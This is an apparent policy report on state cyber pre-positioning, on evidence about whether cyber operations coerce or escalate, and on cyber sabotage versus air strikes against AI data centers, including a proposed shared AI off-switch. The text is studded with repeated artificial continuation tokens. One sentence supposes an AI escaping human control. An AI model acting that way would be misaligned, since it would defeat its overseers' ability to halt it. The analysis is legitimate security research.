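Governments keep secret access to each other's infrastructure in peacetime so they can disrupt it later, a practice called pre-positioning. Chinese hackers have broken into American water, power and transport networks for years, and the United States reportedly prepared similar access in Iran and Russia. These are the closest real examples of the standing threat that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to hold over each other's AI projects. Such access makes sense as preparation for a conflict, but there is no public evidence that it has made a rival change its policy.

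### What planted access is for

A state preparing for war wants access that will work on the day the fighting starts, and it has no reason to reveal that access sooner.

Coercion works only if the target knows about the threat. The threat can be used for deterrence, which means keeping a rival from doing something, such as starting a superintelligence project. It can also be used for compellence, which means making a rival do something, such as allow inspections of its existing clusters, or stop what it is already doing. Compellence is usually considered harder because the rival has to give way visibly.

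The same hidden code could serve any of these purposes, and the state that planted it may change its mind about which one. The best clue to a state's intentions is often whether it tried to keep the access secret.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft and several governments exposed Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. At the time, Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis (Bamber and Shelley, 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*).

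American agencies were more certain by February 2024. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI judged with high confidence that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt physical systems. The agencies had found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Its victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and some were on Guam, a Pacific island with major US bases. In one confirmed case, the hackers had reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

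The access lasted because the hackers kept renewing it. They mostly logged in with stolen passwords, which made their activity look like normal use, and they returned to steal newer passwords. In one network they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

At a December 2024 meeting in Geneva with members of the outgoing Biden administration, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. China had usually blamed a criminal group. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the American delegation took them as an admission.

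If this was a threat, it was an odd one, because China made it about 19 months after the United States had exposed the intrusions, to an administration with only weeks left in office. The reports also mention no specific demand. It may have worked better as a general warning that defending Taiwan could lead to disruption in the United States. There is no public evidence that the United States reduced its support for Taiwan because of the intrusions, but whether they would deter it from intervening in a war can't really be judged before the war.

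The United States responded by hunting for the hackers and disrupting a network of hijacked routers that hid their activity. In July 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA said the hackers had "really failed" to stay in American networks unnoticed, according to The Record's *NSA*. An FBI official added that exposure had forced Chinese groups to abandon some of their methods.

Later findings make this look like a partial success. *Silent Train* (2026), by the telecommunications company Lumen, describes a replacement system that Lumen's researchers had watched since November 2023. Volt Typhoon connected to its targets through short-lived chains of hijacked devices, and its activity increased after the second American disruption of the old network. Lumen notified hundreds of victims over three years. In Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (2026), Lumen's Michael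 Horka said the hackers could build a new chain in less than two minutes and that their sessions averaged roughly four hours. He said the system was hard to disrupt because there was no single network to take down.

Walter may well have been right about the access her agency found, but hackers who can reliably get back into a network have less need to stay there. Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude in *The Cyber Gap* (September 2026) that American efforts to deter these intrusions have not changed China's behavior. They think China wants leverage in peacetime as well as a weapon for wartime, though the public evidence is much stronger for the wartime aim.

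### American plans for Iran and Russia

During Barack Obama's presidency, the United States prepared a cyberattack on Iran in case nuclear diplomacy failed and led to a conflict. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) reports that the plan, code-named Nitro Zeus, would have disabled air defenses, communications and crucial parts of the power grid. At its height, the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel, according to a passage quoted in *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack* (Lin, 2016). The plan was meant to assure Obama that he had alternatives short of full-scale war if Iran attacked the United States or its allies.

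International Business Times' *US reportedly planned cyberattack on Iran's air defences and power grid* reports that Nitro Zeus also called for spending tens of millions of dollars and placing electronic implants in Iranian networks. The United States shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement, and it became public only in February 2016. Iran may have suspected something after Stuxnet, but nobody has shown that it knew of the plan during the negotiations. Nitro Zeus therefore looks like a war plan, and there is no good reason to credit it with bringing about the agreement.

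The American operation against Russia was closer to an open threat. *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2019) reported in June 2019 that the United States had put computer code inside the grid, partly as a warning to President Vladimir Putin. Days before the report, national security adviser John Bolton had said publicly that Washington wanted to tell Russia and other attackers, "You will pay a price." Bloomberg's *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says* reported that the United States had probed the grid since at least 2012, but that there was no evidence it had cut any power.

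President Trump then denied the story and called its publication "a virtual act of Treason", according to The Hill's *US ramping up digital attacks on Russia’s power grid* (2019). These two claims are hard to reconcile, since a false story would reveal no secrets. The Defense Department declined to comment. The Kremlin did not directly confirm the report, but its spokesman accused the United States of preparing "a cyber war", according to the American Foreign Policy Council.

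Officials also told *The New York Times* that they hesitated to brief Trump in detail. They feared he might reverse the operations or discuss them with foreign officials, according to PROFMEX's *New York Times US ramping up cyber attacks on Russia*. Their hesitation would have weakened the warning, because Russian leaders could reasonably doubt that the president would carry it out.

| Case | Apparent purpose | Whether the target knew | Known effect on the target's policy |
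|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | Preparing for a conflict over Taiwan, and perhaps deterring American intervention | Yes, from its own investigations by 2023 | None publicly linked to the access |
| Nitro Zeus | Preparing for a conflict with Iran | No public sign of it before 2016 | None |
| Code in Russia's grid | Deterring Russian cyberattacks, and preparing to retaliate | Yes, from the press by June 2019 at the latest | Unclear |

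Russia had not blacked out an American city before 2019, so the absence of such an attack since then does not show that the warning worked. Russia also kept hacking. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had spied on US government agencies through a corrupted update to SolarWinds software. This spying does not prove that the warning failed, because the United States may have meant to deter only destructive attacks.

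### Why spying looks like preparation for sabotage

A spy and a saboteur both have to break into a network, learn how it works, collect passwords and avoid discovery. They may do the same things for years, so the victim has to guess an intruder's purpose from the target and what the intruder takes.

The American agencies reasoned this way about Volt Typhoon. They said that its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage, and that the hackers studied networks and stole passwords but took no other data. However, in Zetter's *Silent Train* (2026), an article about Lumen's research, Horka says that the hackers also took documents about military operations and network structure. He thinks they are combining espionage with pre-positioning.

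The two accounts may differ because they cover different victims. The agencies' evidence came mainly from utilities and similar organizations, whereas Lumen's victims also included defense contractors and universities that do military research, which have more secrets to steal. A network diagram is useful for both purposes. In The Record's *China may be rehearsing a digital siege, Taiwan warns*, Yuh-Jye Lee, an adviser to Taiwan's National Security Council, says such operations may also be real-world tests of how to paralyze infrastructure.

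U.S. operations can cause the same confusion. SC Magazine's *U.S. drew up scenarios for Iran cyberattack in case of military aggression* reports that the Nitro Zeus implants could also monitor Iran's activities. An Iranian engineer who found one could not have known whether the United States was watching or about to attack. In a crisis, assuming an attack would seem safer, even if the implant had been there for years.

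### When the network belongs to an AI company

An intruder's purpose is even harder to infer from the choice of target when the target is an AI company, because a rival has good reasons to spy on it, steal from it and sabotage it. A government might break in only to check that the company was obeying a treaty, and still gain the access needed to do all three.

| Purpose | What the intruder needs to do | What the company might notice |
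|---|---|---|
| Verifying a limit on training | Read records of what the chips are doing | Unusual access to those records |
| Stealing the model | Read the weights and copy them out | A very large outgoing transfer |
| Disrupting the run | Change or delete files, or control the power or cooling | Perhaps nothing until the attack |

An intruder who only wanted to verify compliance could settle for permission to read a few records, but hackers usually look for an administrator's password, which may allow all three. A company that found the stolen password would have to assume the intruder had the most harmful purpose.

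Access to the building's controls could serve either sabotage or inspection. CISA and its partners named the heating and cooling of server rooms among the systems that Volt Typhoon's access could allow it to manipulate, but an inspector could also use cooling data to estimate how hard a cluster was working.

Cold War arms control avoided this problem because a spy satellite could count missile silos but could not disable them. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification, which included satellites. A government could hardly promise not to interfere with a rival's hackers inside its most important AI project.

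The escalation ladder of Hendrycks and colleagues begins with espionage and moves on to sabotage, but the victim may be unable to tell which step its rival has reached. If the victim expels every intruder, the rival loses information that might have shown the project was harmless, and may then become more willing to attack it.

Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between the main AI powers. A government that found an intruder could then ask for an explanation before responding, though it might not believe the answer.

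### When planted access becomes a threat of force

International law does not clearly forbid planting access. Even governments that consider a breach of sovereignty unlawful in itself have not agreed how much an intruder must change in a network to commit one, and unused code changes very little.

Rule 70 of the *Tallinn Manual* bans threats of unlawful force, but it applies only if a state communicates the threat, explicitly or by implication. Under this rule, Nitro Zeus was not a threat while it remained secret, and Volt Typhoon's access did not become one merely because American investigators found it.

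The Geneva remarks are harder to judge. By linking the intrusions to Taiwan, the Chinese officials may have implied that American intervention would lead to attacks on infrastructure, but the remarks were ambiguous, so this is difficult to prove. The reports also don't specify what China would have done, which matters because contaminating a city's water would almost certainly be a use of force, while closing a port's booking system for a day probably would not.

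The American warning to Russia counts as communication if officials deliberately gave the story to reporters. It may still have been lawful if it meant only that the United States would respond in self-defense to an armed attack. Threatening a destructive blackout in response to ordinary hacking would be much harder to justify.

A saboteur could make a threat of AI sabotage believable by privately showing a rival's leaders part of its access. The legality of the access itself is uncertain, but a message that the saboteur will destroy chips unless the rival stops could be a clearly illegal threat. Keeping the message private would not obviously change that, because the threat would still have reached its target.

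### A jointly controlled off-switch

Governments could instead agree on a way to shut AI systems down. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote two years before *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommends a "symmetric international off-switch" that countries including the United States, Britain and China could use to deactivate AI systems quickly in an emergency. Barnett and Scher ask how countries might move from threatening sabotage to a coordinated off switch. They suggest that letting rivals see each other's projects in order to threaten sabotage could lay the groundwork for an off switch.

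The shutdown mechanism could allow much less than a hacker's access does. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that reports to both its custodian and an international agency how much computation it has done. Scher and colleagues call for research on chips that could verify their location and whether they are training a model or running one. If the chips also accepted a command to stop, the agency could halt a forbidden run without being able to read or alter the weights.

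A mechanism that the host country had consented to would solve several problems that make sabotage a poor threat. The host would maintain the mechanism instead of searching for it, so a routine update would not remove it by accident. Everyone would know that it existed and who had used it. The host's consent would also remove most of the legal difficulties, and the developer could later restart from a checkpoint.

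The hardest question is who could use the switch. If the United States and China both had to agree, the one breaking the rules could refuse. If either could act alone, it might shut down the other's AI industry during a trade dispute. A switch that stopped both countries' clusters at once would discourage such abuse, but the country that was behind in the race would have less to lose by using it. Agreement would be easiest if an AI had escaped human control and both governments wanted it stopped, and much harder if one government only feared that the other was about to win the race.

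The switch would also work only on chips that had the mechanism. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that countries limiting the size of training runs would need ways to check that others were doing the same. Barnett and Scher suggest tracking all AI chips and banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines to make secret projects harder to build. *Keep the Future Human* would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. Older and smuggled chips would remain a problem, and governments might keep planting secret access to deal with them.

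A shared switch would attract hackers, who might use it to stop many clusters. A host government could also try to disable the switch, since it would control the buildings and the chips. But if inspectors caught the tampering, the other parties would have evidence of a specific breach, which would be a clearer red line and a better legal basis for countermeasures than a guess about how close a rival was to superintelligence.

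## What incident datasets, war games and surveys show about coercion and escalation

Cyberattacks between rival states rarely win concessions or provoke a military response, a finding broadly consistent across war games, surveys and datasets of past operations. But nearly all the evidence concerns fairly small attacks. Only a few recorded operations, such as Stuxnet, threatened a project that a government considered vital to its security, and a government might see its bid for superintelligence the same way.

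### How often cyber operations win concessions

The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset covers publicly known cyber operations between rival states. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, two of the researchers behind it, analyzed 272 operations from 2000 to 2016 in a January 2019 paper for the Cato Institute. Only 11, or 4 percent, seemed to have won even a temporary political concession. Most of these were years-long American counterespionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. In every case the attacker also used other means, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats, so the hacking may have contributed little.

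The researchers released a larger version of the dataset in 2022. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that it contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, and that 2.8 percent of them won concessions, down from 4.5 percent in the previous version. The previous version had 266 incidents, so both percentages work out to about 12 concessions, and the 167 additional incidents apparently added none.

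The low rate partly reflects what the dataset counts. Espionage, which usually seeks information rather than concessions, makes up 61 percent of the incidents. Attacks that degrade or destroy the target's systems, the closest match to AI sabotage, make up only 10.7 percent, or about 46 incidents. Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness argued in a 2018 book that only costly and complex attacks of this kind tend to win concessions, according to Comment Central's review, *Cyber Strategy*. Valeriano (2018) noted in *Cyber Strategy*, a talk about the same research, that even these usually fail. If all 12 concessions followed such attacks, at most about one attack in four succeeded, and some of the credit would still belong to the sanctions and threats.

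The dataset also misses most secret successes, such as private threats that worked. It misses secret failures too, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Entrikin and Lucyshyn, in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, add that existing datasets often concentrate on particular threats or famous cases. Concessions are also the wrong measure of success for a saboteur who only wants to delay a rival.

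Victims of cyber operations seldom retaliate severely. Valeriano and Jensen found that 89 of the 272 operations, or 33 percent, drew a cyber response within a year. Most of these responses were low-level, such as defacing a website, and few were more severe than the original attack. Some victims responded in other ways, such as sanctions or indictments. After Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on Albania in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defense clause but expelled Iranian diplomats instead.

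The newer version of the dataset scores severity from 1 to 10, where 10 means the incident directly caused mass deaths. No incident scores above 6. The dataset is therefore good evidence that governments tolerate minor and moderate attacks, but it provides no evidence of how they would respond to very severe ones.

### Cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine and Syria

Concessions are so rare that how researchers classify a few cases can change the result. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, avoided this problem by asking whether cyberattacks changed how much an enemy fought from day to day. They compared 1,841 cyberattacks in the war in eastern Ukraine with 26,289 violent events there, mostly between 2014 and early 2016. If the cyberattacks were working as coercion, violence by one side should have fallen after a burst of cyberattacks by the other.

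Cyberattacks had no reliable effect on the fighting, although physical attacks by each side clearly led to more physical attacks by the other. After 30 days, government operations explained 12 percent of the variation in rebel violence, while cyberattacks explained at most 2 percent of the variation in either side's violence. The hackers did not seem to respond to each other either. Data from Syria, covering 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave similar results.

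Some of the hackers wanted to coerce the other side. The leader of one Ukrainian group vowed to attack every day until the rebels laid down their arms. But most of the attacks were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stopped working. Some experts Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed suspected that Russia avoided more aggressive attacks to protect its access for spying. The study is strong evidence that harassment does not change the course of a war, but weak evidence about the effects of sabotaging an expensive, specialized target.

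Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion*, found that Russia's cyberattacks fell far short of what commentators had predicted before the full-scale invasion in 2022. Some had expected a major cyber campaign alongside the fighting, and others had expected one instead of it.

### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers one explanation for these poor results. Hackers have to work secretly through systems that belong to somebody else, so he argues that they face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effects, and control over the system and what happens to it. Improving one tends to worsen the others. He tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine, using interviews with 23 people, leaked documents and technical reports.

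| Operation | Time from start to finish | What happened | Strategic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff restored the computers from backups before the vote | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Engineers restored power within six hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Engineers restored power in 75 minutes, and an attempt at lasting damage failed | Negligible |
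| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | The malware destroyed data on a huge scale and spread far beyond Ukraine | Significant |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | The malware caused a small disruption and stayed under control | Negligible |

Only NotPetya did measurable strategic harm. It reduced Ukraine's economic output because the hackers lost control of the malware. An attack on an AI project would need to stay under the attackers' control and be fast. The most ambitious operation in the table took 31 months to prepare, more than ten times as long as a 90-day training run.

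Five operations are too few to establish a general rule, and the same Russian group carried out four of them. Maschmeyer also measures control partly by whether an operation produced its intended effects and how quickly the victim undid them, so a failed operation almost automatically scores low on control. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) argues that the theory ignores several key factors and so underestimates what cyber operations can do. Still, the five operations show that skilled hackers with years of practice against the same country often achieved very little.

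### How players respond in war games

In war games, players act as officials responding to an invented crisis, which lets researchers study situations that have never happened. Political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider examined American games from 2011 to 2016. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019) reports that the government officials who played in those games were reluctant to escalate. They launched cyberattacks only after conventional military strikes, and worried that the cyberattacks would raise the risk of nuclear war.

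This caution is reassuring, but it complicates the case for cyber sabotage as an alternative to air strikes, because the officials treated cyberattacks as a step to take after bombing had begun rather than a way to avoid it.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, reports on a later war game with 580 players about cyberattacks on nuclear forces. Players who feared their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who overestimated their ability to hack the enemy's weapons, which encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks.

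*De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, by Valeriano and Jensen, tested the effect of cyber options more directly. They gave 400 people briefing papers about a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, Green and Purple. They randomly assigned 100 people to each of four versions, which differed in whether the rival seemed to be using cyber means and whether the players could use them to respond. Players stated an initial preference and then chose three actions from a list that ranged from conciliatory to aggressive.

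| Version of the crisis | Preferred to de-escalate | Preferred to escalate | Chose at least one action from the more aggressive half of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival uses cyber means, and players can too | 41 | 5 | 35 |
| Rival uses cyber means, but players cannot | 44 | 3 | 50 |
| Rival does not use cyber means, but players can | 57 | 7 | 21 |
| Neither side uses cyber means | 28 | 5 | 48 |

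Most of the others preferred a proportional response. Only 20 of the 400 said they wanted to escalate, but 154 then chose at least one of the more aggressive actions. Having cyber options seemed to make players less aggressive. Of the players who had them, 28 percent chose an aggressive action, compared with 49 percent of those without them. Valeriano and Jensen conclude that cyber operations can serve as an "off-ramp", a way for a government to respond without going to war.

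In a real crisis in June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone. The United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes, and the crisis passed.

The experiment is less informative about how a victim of sabotage would react. In the two versions where the rival used cyber means, 85 of 200 players preferred to de-escalate, as did 85 of 200 in the two versions where it did not, so the rival's use of cyber means made no overall difference. More players preferred to de-escalate when they had a cyber response available themselves. A country that had just lost its best training run might want to retaliate in kind, but it could do so only if it had access to a suitable target. Another limitation is that more than half the players were students.

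War game players may be bolder than actual leaders because they can't lose a real war or their jobs, or calmer because they don't feel the anger and political pressure of a real attack. In MIRI's AI exercises, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither, which fits the finding that cyberattacks are a poor means of coercion. But some of those games also included missile strikes, so they offer less support for the idea that sabotage doesn't escalate.

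### Who supports retaliation

In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Schneider used a survey experiment to compare how Americans respond to cyberattacks and other attacks. They gave randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the same scenario and compared their answers. Valeriano and Jensen report that respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when they thought it did about as much harm as other kinds of attack.

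The result suggests that a government would feel less public pressure to respond with bombing if malware had destroyed its chips than if a missile had. It might have the same legal right to do so in either case, because the legal test of scale and effects does not distinguish between the two.

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of whether covertness matters, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) point out that cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects. They cite this similarity to support the possibility that people who can't easily tell cyber operations from physical ones will demand similar responses to both. The public may therefore be less forgiving of cyberattacks than the 2019 result implies.

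Other surveys also found restraint, though it was not unanimous. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports that Jensen and Valeriano put a crisis to 800 people online in 2018. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and the remaining 18 percent preferred more aggressive measures. Jensen and Valeriano then surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel about a hypothetical dispute between Green and Purple. The Atlantic Council brief concludes that even countries with more hawkish attitudes tend to avoid military force when they can respond by cyber means.

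The public does not decide whether to retaliate. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) instead surveyed cadets at the US Military Academy, who are at least future officers. It distinguished the chance that a victim escalates from the intensity of its response. On a ten-step ladder of violence, answering a step 1 attack at step 2 is escalation, but it does far less harm than answering a step 9 attack at step 8, which is de-escalation.

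The cadets were more likely to escalate after a deniable attack, whether by hackers or a proxy group, than after an undeniable one, but they chose milder responses. For a state that sabotages a rival's AI projects, deniability would therefore lower the danger of war but raise the chance of some retaliation, such as sabotage of its own projects. A series of small escalations could still build into a serious conflict, which an experiment about a single response would not show.

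Political elites may think similarly. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which elites in the United States, Singapore and India judged an action's intensity partly by its visibility. Quietly corrupting a model would presumably seem less intense than an explosion at a data center, even if both delayed the rival by the same amount of time.

### Whether a prized AI project would be different

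The finding that cyberattacks rarely coerce probably applies to a prized AI project, because a government would be especially reluctant to give it up. Maschmeyer's later article, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), argues that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Few goals would be more important or urgent than stopping a rival's superintelligence.

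The closest recorded cases are attacks on weapons programs. Besides Stuxnet, the Cato Institute paper describes American cyber operations against the guidance and control systems of North Korean missiles before or during test launches. The operations neither halted the missile program nor led to a wider conflict. This is modest evidence that a state may tolerate sabotage even of a project it values highly. However, North Korea and Iran were much weaker than the United States, and either would have risked a great deal by retaliating with force.

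China and the United States are more evenly matched. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns policymakers not to count on cyber operations to de-escalate a crisis, partly because nobody has seen them used that way in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that whether cyber operations calm or inflame a dispute depends on the geopolitical conditions. On this view, decades of restraint in ordinary times are weak evidence of how one side would act if it thought it was about to lose an AI race for good.

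Sukin and Hedgecock's explanation for mild responses also depends on low stakes. They reason that states use deniable attacks over lesser issues, which are not worth a large escalation. A victim that had lost a year's lead in AI might think a much stronger response was worthwhile, and the attacker would have no precedent of a country quietly accepting such a loss.

The risk of escalation would be especially high if the cluster also did military work. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a nuclear-armed state in a conventional war might mistake spying on its nuclear systems for an attack on them, and feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. A saboteur could try to avoid clusters connected to such systems, but they would be hard to identify if the government kept its military AI secret.

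## Sabotage compared with air strikes

Bombing an AI site would probably do more lasting damage than hacking it, but would carry a much greater risk of war. Iran's nuclear site at Natanz allows a rough comparison. Stuxnet hit it in 2009 and 2010, a power failure that Iran blamed on sabotage followed in April 2021, and it was bombed in June 2025. Air attacks on several data centers in 2026 provide newer evidence.

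### The later attacks on Natanz

On April 11, 2021, the day after Iran started new centrifuges at Natanz, the plant lost power. Israeli media initially suggested a cyberattack. But intelligence officials told *The New York Times* that a large explosion had destroyed the protected power system supplying the underground centrifuges, and that Iran might need at least nine months to restore production. Iran's foreign ministry admitted damage to some IR-1 centrifuges, while an Iranian parliamentary official put the losses in the thousands. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially admit responsibility.

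The attack slowed Iran's enrichment. The IAEA estimated that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium grew by about 273 kilograms that quarter, roughly half the previous quarter's growth. Within a week of the attack, however, Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 percent in a separate pilot plant at the same site. Its previous maximum was 20 percent, and bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. President Hassan Rouhani presented the move as a response to the attack. Iran may have wanted to enrich to 60 percent anyway, but the sabotage gave it an opportunity to do so.

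On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran and destroyed the pilot plant at Natanz and much of the site's electricity supply. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought the sudden loss of power had probably wrecked or badly damaged the roughly 15,000 centrifuges underground. On June 22 the United States dropped two of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and twelve on the enrichment plant at Fordow.

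An early American military intelligence assessment, which soon leaked, put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months. The CIA said that rebuilding key facilities would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

| Attack | Damage at Natanz | Estimates of the delay | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|
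| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | From under three months to two years | Played down the damage and kept enriching |
| Power failure, April 2021 | The internal power system and an unknown number of centrifuges | At least nine months to restore production | Blamed Israel and began enriching to 60 percent |
| Bombing, June 2025 | The pilot plant, the power supply and probably most centrifuges | From a few months to about two years, for the whole program | Fired missiles at Israel and an American base, and stopped cooperating with inspectors |

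Iran's missiles killed around 30 people in Israel. Iran gave warning before it fired at an American base in Qatar, and nobody died there. After Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, the agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026, so the earlier bombing evidently had not settled the dispute.

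The estimates for Stuxnet and the bombing overlap, but that doesn't mean the two did equal harm. The 2025 figures cover several sites and come from a war in which Israel also killed Iranian nuclear scientists. Some of the people making the estimates worked for the governments that had dropped the bombs. Iran also had better centrifuges and far more experience in 2025 than in 2009, so it may have been able to recover faster from the same amount of damage.

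The 2021 attack is a poor test of cyber sabotage because the attackers probably smuggled in a bomb. Centrifuges can also break when they suddenly lose power, whereas AI chips normally restart, so an attacker who cut the power to a training cluster could not expect the damage that Grossi described.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf

Starting on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* says Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, and counts about 60 AWS services out of action. The drones damaged buildings and cut off power, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage.

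Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that one can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed because the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. In September AWS said it could not recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was also effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had nevertheless restarted elsewhere from backups or surviving copies, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes.

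An AI developer that had stored a recent checkpoint in another country would similarly keep its model. It would still need another cluster to finish training, and large clusters are much scarcer than ordinary cloud servers.

Any separate response to these strikes is hard to identify because the countries involved were already fighting, but the strikes may have affected investment in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Stargate UAE, a planned ten-square-mile campus that Iran had explicitly threatened, is now under review. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed. This is perhaps the closest real case of a threat of air strikes impeding an AI project, and the threat was believable because Iran had already carried out such strikes. However, the review may only lead the developers to build somewhere safer.

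### Drone strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September 2026. Ukraine's prime minister said the strikes had damaged about ten in Kyiv that month, according to Radio Svoboda's Pervak. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that one company kept all its services running from backup sites, while another had to shut down, interrupting several television channels. Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers were processing military intelligence.

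Ukraine's drones then hit three of the six data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, between October 8 and 11. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the sites in Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and the one in Kaluga lost part of its equipment. Kyiv called this a response to the Russian strikes. *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky, who did not claim the attacks, as saying, "we always respond in mirror-like fashion".

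The disruption reached people with no connection to AI or the war. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes frozen payment accounts, trouble with glucose monitoring for diabetics, and failed taxi orders as far away as Kyrgyzstan. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Yandex needed about three weeks to restore the key functions of all its services. A month after the strikes, Yandex said that about 3 percent of the affected cloud customers' data was permanently lost, though customers who had turned on automated backups lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Radio Svoboda's Russian service reported that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive.

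The damaged sites also housed the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its language models. Four specialists thought the machines were badly damaged, mainly because the cooling system drew in outside air and could have covered the electronics with soot. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) suggested that cleaning could take months and replacing the Nvidia chips years. But Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reported Yandex's October 26 statement that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites.

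Yandex has an obvious interest in playing down its losses, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed its statement. If it is true, the strikes still stopped two of the supercomputers for at least 18 days. That would make a 90-day training run about a fifth longer, which is far less than the delay of years some people had predicted. Yandex apparently moved the most valuable contents of two data centers in under three weeks, although the Council on Foreign Relations says that data centers can't move when threatened. But Yandex's supercomputers had fewer than 4,000 chips in total when it unveiled them in 2021, and moving 100,000 would be much harder.

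None of these strikes seems to have been meant to stop a forbidden training run. No international agreement limiting such runs was in force, and Russia is years behind the United States and China in AI. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider Ukrainian campaign against businesses important to Russia's economy. Ukraine might have chosen Sasovo partly for its supercomputers, but there is no public evidence of this.

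All the attackers were also already at war. Ukraine bombed data centers in a nuclear-armed country without provoking a nuclear response, but Russia had been bombing Ukraine for years. The United States and China would be in a very different position if one bombed the other's data centers in peacetime.

### Five questions about each method

| Question | Cyber sabotage | Air strikes |
|---|---|---|
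| Would a government do it? | Probably, since governments already hack each other routinely | Yes against some weaker enemies, but probably only in desperation against a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime |
| Would it work? | Uncertain, because it depends on secret access that may fail | Very likely to close the site, but less likely to destroy every chip or any copies elsewhere |
| How long is the delay? | Hours for a power cut, and days or weeks for a corrupted run that the developer detects | Weeks if the chips survive, and months or years if they don't and are hard to replace |
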